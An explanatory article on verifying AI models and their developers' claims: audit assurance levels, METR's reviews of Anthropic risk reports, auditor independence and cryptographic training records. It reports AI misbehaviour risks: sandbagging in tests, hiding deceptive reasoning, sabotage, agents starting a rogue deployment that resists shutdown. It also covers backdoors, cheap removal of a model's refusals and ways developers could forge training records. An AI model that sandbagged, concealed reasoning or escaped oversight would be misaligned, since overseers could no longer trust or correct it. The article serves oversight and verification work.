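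Outsiders could measure that frequency by making at least several hundred thousand calls. The cause is much harder to establish. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, though researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought it was more likely left over. Alibaba could search its training data for similar commands, but outsiders can't. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October and puts the model's downloads at more than three million.

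The hospital can protect itself from such uploads without knowing their cause. If the computer that runs the model has no outside connection, the upload fails whether a spy planned it or the model learned the behavior by accident. This kind of protection limits what the model can do to other systems, but it can't correct the model's answers, such as a summary that omits an allergy.

### Which worries could testing settle?

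The chairmen's report combines worries about how the models behave with worries about where they came from and who supplies them.

| Worry | What outsiders can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data may reach China | Whether the computers running the model can send anything out | Little, if the company runs its own copy and controls its connections |
| Answers may follow the Communist Party's line | How often they do so, by topic and language | Topics and wording that nobody has tried |
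| Some customers may get weaker code | Whether a suspected group does | Groups that nobody suspects |
| Criminals may use the models for hacking | How capable the models are and how easily their safeguards come off | Who has downloaded them |
| The developers may have copied American models | Similarities in the models' answers | How those similarities arose |
| Companies may come to depend on Chinese suppliers | How long it takes to switch | Future prices, licences and export rules |

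The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). On dependence, DoorDash told them that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

Testing has largely confirmed the worry about hacking, and publishing the weights makes the danger worse. According to the report, about $4,400 was enough to cut GLM-5.3's refusals from roughly 95% of requests to between 3% and 6%. Nobody can take the weights back from people who already have them. Publication lets the hospital examine a model, but it also gives attackers a copy to practise on.

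Showing that a developer trained its model on another company's model requires evidence other than the weights. US agencies accused leading Chinese developers of using false accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. The American companies' account records can support that accusation. Similarity between the models' answers is weaker evidence, because it might also come from training on the same public text.

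Neither tests nor inspection can rule out that a developer, or a government that controls it, has planted a backdoor. A model's origin therefore still matters, because it affects how likely a backdoor was before anyone ran a test. A company that has reason to think a developer answers to a hostile government should start with a higher estimate. Tests and inspection can't rule out a backdoor in an American open-weight model either, although its developer would probably be easier to sue.

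### Publishing the data as well

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has tried to narrow that gap with its OLMo models. Since 2024 it has published their weights along with the training data, the code and many versions saved during training. Its tool OLMoTrace searches the training data for long passages that match a model's answer word for word.

With such a model, the hospital's staff could search the training data for advertising about a drug or see which medical sources the developer had used. A tester could check whether the data included the questions in a benchmark, which nobody outside Z.ai could do for GLM-5.2. If the model behaved oddly, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did, outsiders could look for documents that might have caused the behavior. OLMo models have generally been less capable than the leading open-weight models, so the hospital might have to accept poorer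 summaries.

All this assumes that the published data are the data Ai2 used. Ai2 has little obvious reason to lie, but a verifier who won't take its word has to repeat the training and compare the results. Training at roughly the scale of Ai2's 2025 model with 32 billion weights means running 1,024 chips for eight weeks, which costs about $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Training the most capable models costs far more.

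Repeating a training run also rarely gives exactly the same weights, even with the same data and code. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A chip that keeps three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 as 4. Real chips keep more digits, but many of them work in parallel and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences grow over a long run.

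Developers can make training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every calculation and recording every random choice. This can slow training, and a verifier would need to use the same software and the same kind and number of chips. Without these measures, the verifier gets a similar model and has to decide whether it is similar enough.

A verifier can't confirm that a developer published all its training data by retraining the model and comparing average test scores. Suppose a dishonest developer withheld 1,000 documents that had taught its model to favour one manufacturer's drugs. A model retrained on the published data might get the same scores on every standard test, and differ only in not favouring those drugs. The verifier would notice the difference only by asking both models about that manufacturer's drugs.

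## How far can outside auditors replace trust in the developer?

Retraining a model costs too much for almost any customer, and most developers won't show strangers their data or internal records. In an audit, the developer instead shows its confidential evidence to an outside expert, who tells the public whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Readers then have to trust the auditor, who may have accepted some of the developer's statements without checking them. Auditors call these statements "representations". The more an audit relies on them, the less it adds to the developer's own report.

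### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish and how much it has to assume. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 programme of verifiable claims, was by then at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they may gain if developers commission more audits.

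An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system and typically takes a few weeks. The auditor questions several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning, and can switch off the filters that block some inputs and outputs. The company supplies an overview of its safety measures, an organisation chart and written representations. With this access, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor would miss abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed training runs, and deliberate concealment of any kind. In the earlier example with invented figures, this audit would count as a test that a deceiver can spoil.

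At AAL-2 the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and uses the company's documents mainly to decide where to look. The company provides samples of its activity logs, records of its computing use, and the probabilities the model gives each possible next word. The auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, interviews staff in several departments, and compares the written rules for releasing a model with what people actually did. The auditor also checks that customers are getting the model being audited. Such an audit can reveal that a company was careless or published only its best results. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

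Whether an auditor can assume the company isn't hiding reports matters more than how many reports the auditor reads. Suppose a company has 200 internal test reports, four of which describe a serious fault. An auditor who reads 20 at random has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one of the four, and an auditor who reads 100 has about a 94% chance. If the company leaves those four off the list it hands over, the chance is zero even if the auditor reads everything on the list.

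AAL-3 is designed to make such omissions much harder. The lead auditor stays for several years, has white-box access to all the company's models, and may examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. Automated monitoring tracks the company's models and its use of computing power, with cryptographic records such as proofs of training, and certificates lapse when something important changes. Brundage and colleagues expect this to reveal most concealment, including any large training run the company tried to hide. This depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-3 could fail if the company compromises the monitoring equipment, if several parties collude, or if someone tampers with the chips before they arrive. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

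Of the four levels, only AAL-4 is meant to produce evidence that would hold up against a determined and well-funded liar. AAL-4 auditors assume from the start that the company is trying to deceive them. Several separately chosen teams, with no shared dependencies, inspect buildings without warning, take chips apart to look for tampering, and attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses. They also offer rewards to employees who reveal unrecorded computing. The aim is to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, perhaps to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The remaining risks are a trick that no designer of the system has thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

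| Level | Estimated cost | When it would be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Several published examples |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Some elements in use |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | No publicly known example |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | No publicly known example |

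Brundage and colleagues called the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for those companies. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue.

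### What an evaluator takes on trust

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that has disputed Anthropic's view of its own risks, was reviewing developers' claims before anyone proposed these levels. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR could run the model and read its reasoning, but only OpenAI could see some facts that might have made the results misleading. METR therefore asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, which it called an assurance checklist, and had to accept the answers largely on trust.

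METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints the full wording of a similar checklist. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to its safety thresholds, that it hadn't penalised the model for reasoning about deception, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. A false answer to any of these could make a good test result worthless. If Anthropic had penalised reasoning about deception, for instance, an evaluator who found none would have learned little. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would let more people notice a false one.

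METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw Anthropic's unredacted report, a critical review by an Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers to its questions. It agreed that the risk was low.

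Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but it would probably have stood if METR hadn't asked for details.

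METR tried to check other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. It also had only Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety policy in connection with sabotage. The review took about ten weeks, longer than a typical AAL-1 audit, but it relied on the company's own statements about as much as an audit at that level does.

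The exchange improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

### Where the evaluator disagreed

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic shared the unredacted text and other materials. It found the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Because Anthropic had revised the report in the meantime, METR published a review of each version and explained the differences, so readers could see both the original criticisms and the revised text.

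METR (2026) was harsher in May, concluding that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Small surveys can rule out very little in any case. If ten randomly chosen employees all answered "no", about a quarter of the staff might still think "yes".

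METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. This evidence was better than the survey and depended less on Anthropic. An evaluator can find a bad argument by checking a company's reasoning, but needs other evidence to judge whether the conclusion is true.

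METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic had shared some of it with METR during other projects. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of the report.

A later disagreement concerned how Anthropic's public and private reports differed. Anthropic publicly reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor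 of 1.97.

The public sentence was not clearly false, but it left readers with more confidence than Anthropic had expressed in private. The difference mattered because a doubling was close to the company's threshold for an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have noticed the difference, so access to confidential documents was worth more here than another round of tests.

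### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before METR could publish it. Sato, a METR staff member, later wrote on the LessWrong forum that the two sides had removed details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers had to trust Sato on this, and they couldn't see exactly what OpenAI had promised.

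Anthropic's control over the October 2025 review was looser. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that gave Anthropic the right to review the text, but understood informally that the company would only look for confidential information. Anthropic asked for no changes. METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's own report and found the redactions relatively small and reasonable. The checklist's questions were public, but METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

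For a more ambitious assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down. Much of the evidence about the companies' monitoring came from the companies themselves.

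No company had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements. Each could still remove its own non-public information, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also leave the project unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information. A company with alarming results could therefore have been left out of the report without readers knowing, much as unfavourable antidepressant trials were left out of journals.

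METR also acknowledged that it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

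Later in the year, METR studied one company much more closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR could choose how to analyse the data but relied on Anthropic to supply most of it.

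The public saw little of the evidence for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

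Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be good, since details of how a company speeds up its research are commercially valuable, and someone worried about the pace of AI might not want them published either. But a reader can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR went from one interview to about 15 and saw far more of Anthropic's data, while outsiders lost most of their ability to check METR's reasoning and so had to trust METR more.

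The November assessment also gives a rough check on the estimated costs. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a person-year, or some $260,000 if each person costs $500,000 a year. That is well below the $1 million estimated for AAL-2, but METR studied only one question, while an AAL-2 audit looks at a company's practices more broadly. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's staff time and the model use it provided free. The project resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and access to internal records, so the forecast that this level would be feasible by mid-2026 seems to have been roughly right for at least one willing company.

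### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still write a favourable report to keep a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain factories there had to submit an outside auditor's pollution measurements every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 such factories to different rules for two years.

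- The organisers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Out of every 100 factories, 93 passed, and 52 of those were over the limit if all the reported violations were correct. A clean audit therefore lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

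Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, and the factories were otherwise the same, only about 20% of those with clean audits would have been over the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the old system had corrupted ordinary auditors rather than merely attracting bad ones.

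The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the central fund and the repeat measurements. Measuring soot is also simpler than judging an AI model. A second measurement may expose an auditor who passes a dirty chimney, but honest evaluators can disagree about a model's risks, which makes a lenient evaluator harder to detect.

Accounting and finance provide less controlled evidence of the same problem. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Bond issuers likewise pay the agencies that rate their bonds. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some would have failed even if every rating had been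 honest, because house prices fell much further than most people expected.

METR avoids the most obvious of these conflicts. It runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although developers give it access and let it use their models for free. But the companies still decide whether to work with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to do its work is operationally dependent in at least one important sense.

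Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. To arrange this, a public body could follow the model of Gujarat's rules by collecting the fees, choosing the auditor from an approved list, and occasionally sending a second auditor to repeat the work.

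Customers could also pay for audits. If 100 hospitals shared the cost of a $1 million audit, each would spend $10,000, and the auditor would be working for them. They could ask it to check whether the model misses patients' allergies, which METR's reviews of catastrophic risk don't cover. The developer would still have to give the auditor access, but the hospitals could make that a condition of buying the model.

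### Government testers

Developers don't pay or appoint government testers, who can bring expertise and classified information that private auditors lack. But in the United States and Britain, these testers have mostly relied on developers to voluntarily give them access to private models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both organizations versions of its models without the usual protections, along with details of how those protections worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found an attack that took control of ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

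The testers found real problems, but the companies chose what to give them, and the accounts of the testing come from the companies. The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can require access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer that refuses.

Governments have their own reasons to want particular results, as the American government's comments on Chinese models suggested. A government that wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors may not look very hard for faults in their products. If an American and a European tester agreed about a model, the hospital would have more reason to believe them than if both testers answered to the same minister.

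### The deadline of 31 December

The United States now has a voluntary scheme for outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September 2026 on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in early December.

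By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, a month before it adopts the standards the auditor is supposed to apply.

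Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, criticises the accord for not specifying who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in rules that require accreditation, but anyone can check the accord's text for the missing definitions. The accreditation she proposes would exclude some unqualified firms, but qualified firms can also fail, as Andersen did.

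Anthropic had already done more than the deadline required. In October it announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access" and was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and office space, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Another signatory could meet the same pledge with an AAL-1 audit of one product, or with less.

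### Can an audit do harm?

Some critics think that a weak audit is worse than none because it reassures people who would otherwise have stayed cautious. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

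An audit that is accurate about what it examined can also mislead people about the company, and Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The auditor may have studied the best-behaved of many models, or a version whose filters the company later relaxed. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to steal. A hospital that reads a report on one of these matters as a general endorsement will believe more than the auditor said.

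METR's record partly answers Gyges. An evaluator that existed only to make Anthropic's reports look good probably would not have announced that one of them failed to support its conclusion, or that the company might have crossed its own threshold without saying so. Much of what critics know about METR's weaknesses also comes from METR, and such admissions are fairly credible. Still, in its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was low, perhaps because it was. Outsiders will learn more about METR's independence if it ever concludes that a model is too dangerous and the developer wants to release it anyway.

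Whether a weak audit does harm depends partly on what people stop doing because of it. In the invented example, a hospital that relies on the developer's clean report and an audit that a deceiver can spoil faces a 2.3% chance of a serious fault. If the hospital also ran its own independent test, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. If it skipped that test because of the audit, the chance would stay at 2.3%, compared with 0.6% for a hospital that ran the test without having heard of the audit.

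An auditor can make this mistake less likely by stating the level of the audit, the exact version of the model, and each claim it accepted from the developer. The hospital could then see what it still had to check for itself. METR has published the questions on its checklist, but a customer would also need the developer's answers, preferably in a form it could enforce in court.

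## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

Auditors are best able to find behaviour that a developer planted in a model when they have the training data, but they can't tell whether the developer has given them all of it. Repeating the whole training run is too expensive for almost anyone. Computer scientists have therefore been developing training records that outsiders can partly check and that a dishonest developer would find very hard to fake. Most of these methods start with a cryptographic commitment.

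### Fixing the data in advance

A commitment is a published value that binds its author to hidden data. The simplest kind is a hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its training data in March, it can't pass off different data as the original in June, because the hash wouldn't match. Different files with the same hash must exist, but nobody knows a feasible way to find a pair for a good modern hash function.

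A plain hash can reveal data that are easy to guess. If a hospital published the hash of a patient's date of birth, anyone could hash all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and see which one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing, and keeping the number secret until it reveals both.

A developer can use a Merkle tree to reveal one document without revealing the rest. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash is left. It publishes only that hash. To prove later that a particular document was among a billion, it shows the document and about 30 hashes, one for each level of the tree. Anyone can then recompute the published hash from these.

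A commitment stops the developer from later changing its claim about the training data, but doesn't show that the claim is true. The developer could commit to a million harmless documents and then train on those plus one it left out. To rule that out, a verifier needs evidence that the finished weights came from the committed data alone.

### Replaying a few steps

Training is a long series of steps. In each one, the developer's computers take the current weights and a batch of data, work out how to reduce the model's errors on that batch, and adjust the weights slightly. Training also carries a set of running totals, called the optimiser state, from one step to the next. Anyone who has the weights, the optimiser state, the batch and the procedure can repeat one step without repeating those before it, so they can spot-check the training.

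1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and its procedure.
2. At every step, it adds an entry to a record, with commitments to the weights before the step, the batch of data, and the weights afterwards.
3. Once the developer can no longer change the entries, the verifier picks some steps at random.
4. The developer or the verifier replays those steps, and the verifier checks that the results match the record.

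Each step must start from the weights the previous step produced, so the entries form an unbroken path from the starting weights to the finished model. The hospital can compare the last entry with the model it uses. If the developer knew in advance which steps the verifier would check, it could cheat on the rest.

If the verifier replays each step with probability *p*, and *k* of the steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

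1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| False steps | Chance of catching at least one when *p* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Replaying 1% of a training run takes little compute and works well against a developer that falsifies many steps. But to have a 95% chance of catching a single false step, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run.

A single false entry in the training record can hide what a model was trained on. Suppose a developer trains two models, one honestly and one on undisclosed documents that favour a manufacturer's drugs. It records the honest run up to a certain step, then writes a false entry that jumps to the other model's weights, and continues the record from there. Researchers call this gluing. Replaying a random 1% of the steps would catch the false entry only 1% of the time.

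The verifier can also look for the jump directly. Weights normally move only a little at each step, so a jump to a different model stands out, and the verifier can choose to replay that step. To avoid a large jump, the developer would have to spread the change over many false steps, which random replay is good at catching. The two checks are therefore much stronger together, provided that the verifier can measure how far the weights moved.

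### The first proposals

The idea of replaying parts of a training run comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a scheme for settling disputes over who owned a model. The developer saved copies of the weights at intervals, and a verifier could retrain the model from one copy to the next. A thief who had taken only the finished model would have to forge the earlier copies, and the scheme counted a forgery as a threat only if it took less computation than the original training. That standard is sensible for thieves, but a developer with something to hide might willingly use more computation than that.

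Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records. A forger could choose starting weights close to the finished ones and claim they were random. It could also construct training data to push the weights in any direction.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to establish which data produced a model, even when a dishonest developer has a lot of computing power. Its method makes the starting weights and the order of training depend on the data. The developer hashes its entire dataset together with a short number of its choice, then uses the result to seed a random-number generator that produces both. Changing one word in one document gives completely different starting weights and a different order. The developer can't design data to suit the starting weights, because it doesn't know those weights until the data are final.

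Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs no retraining. A language model does noticeably better on text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore take some of the documents the developer says it used in a given stretch of training and check whether the model improved on them at that point. Tests on 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. In experiments with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, the tests detected gluing and attempts to disguise the jump with invented intermediate weights.

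But a verifier can run this test only on documents it knows about. The test can show that a developer skipped data it claimed to have used, while the hospital is more worried about data the developer used and didn't mention. Retraining a stretch of the run can reveal extra data, because it changes the resulting weights. Choi and colleagues warned that their method would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, and so could not yet detect an inserted backdoor. The method also didn't cover reinforcement learning, and it required the verifier to see the data and the weights.

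### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) designed a system that records every step of a training run. They built it mainly so AI researchers could trust each other's published results, and they run a public leaderboard for runs that come with such a record.

Saving the weights at every step would take far too much storage. A copy of a model with 2 billion weights fills about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies from 100,000 steps would fill 400 terabytes. Liu and Sharma instead calculate a small "sketch" of the weights at each step and record a hash of it.

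To see how a sketch works, suppose a model has three weights: 2, 5 and 1. The sketch consists of their plain sum, 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, and a weighted sum, 2 + (2 × 5) + (3 × 1) = 15. If a cheating developer changes only one weight, the plain sum changes. If the developer changes two weights but keeps the plain sum at 8, the weighted sum changes. Keeping both sums the same requires changing all three weights, for example to 3, 3 and 2. The real system multiplies each row of weights by many random sets of numbers, but there too, a change that leaves the sketch intact can't be confined to a few weights.

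Each entry in the record also contains a hash of the entry before it, so nobody can alter or remove an entry without breaking every later one. A program signs each entry with a secret key and then replaces the key, so someone who steals the current key can't rewrite earlier entries.

The record includes fingerprints of short passages from the training data. A verifier can check whether a benchmark question was in the data by calculating the question's fingerprint and looking for it in the record, without seeing the data. This works only for exact passages, because a reworded question or drug advertisement would have a different fingerprint.

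### Keeping the draw secret from the developer

In this system, the developer's own chips run the replays while training continues. A program picks the steps to replay, supervises the replays and signs the results, so the verifier only has to check the finished record afterwards. This takes little compute and keeps the training data private, though the verifier needs the starting and finished weights.

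The program picks which steps to replay using a calculation that depends on the record and on a secret kept from the developer. If the developer could do the calculation, it would know whether the program was about to replay a false step. It could then change something trivial, such as the order of two documents, and try again. Because the program picks only 1 step in 100, the developer would rarely need more than one extra attempt, and could fill the record with false steps.

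The guarantee depends on hiding a secret from the developer inside a program that runs on the developer's computers. The practical version hides it by obfuscation, which means scrambling the program so that people can't easily extract its keys or change what it does. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that a developer can't defeat the obfuscation, and they describe some of the protection against tampering as "best-effort" because the program shares software with the developer's own code. A rich developer could spend months taking the program apart, and if it extracted the keys, it could sign any record it liked.

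A developer can prove cryptographically that the training program ran as written. Trusted hardware, in which a chip signs a record of each step, is faster but less secure. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the hardware approach for models that several organisations train together.

### What the system caught

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, replaying 1% of the steps. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this on two chips, which spend a lot of time during training waiting to exchange data, and the extra work can be done while they wait. If the extra time stayed at 19% for a training run that costs $2.75 million, the record would add about $520,000. It would save money for anyone else who wanted to check the run, since repeating it would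 cost each of them the full $2.75 million.

The system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. In these tests, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run. A developer that joined two runs with one false step would be much harder to catch, because a verifier that replays 1% of the steps has only a 1% chance of replaying the false one. The verifier also can't easily look for the jump in the weights between the two runs, because the record contains hashes of the sketches, and hashes don't show how far apart two sets of weights are.

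The mathematical guarantee is also weaker against a developer who alters the weights directly and leaves the sketch unchanged. When the program replays a step, it compares the full optimiser state, but only the sketch and one randomly chosen weight from the model itself. Training on undeclared documents changes the optimiser state, so the simple formula applies to that kind of cheating. But if each false step directly altered 1% of the weights without changing the sketch, a replay would detect it only 1 time in 100. The chance of catching a given false step would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of catching at least one of 300 would fall from 95% to about 3%.

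Such an attack may be hard to carry out in practice. Liu and Sharma tried it on a model with 100 million weights, searching for altered weights that would pass the sketch but behave differently on chosen text. The sketch detected every attempt they reported, and the search could not change behaviour on that text much without damaging the model in general. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one search by the system's designers.

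The replay takes the training program and the starting weights as given, which leaves two other loopholes. A developer could hide data inside the program, so the system measures the program's size, which would reveal a large amount of hidden data. The developer could also start from weights it had already trained in secret. Liu and Sharma's guarantee doesn't cover this, but a verifier could prevent it by requiring random starting weights generated by a public procedure.

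### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. The usual illustration involves a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend wants to prove that they differ, without telling him which is which. He hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than 1 in a million, so after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is red.

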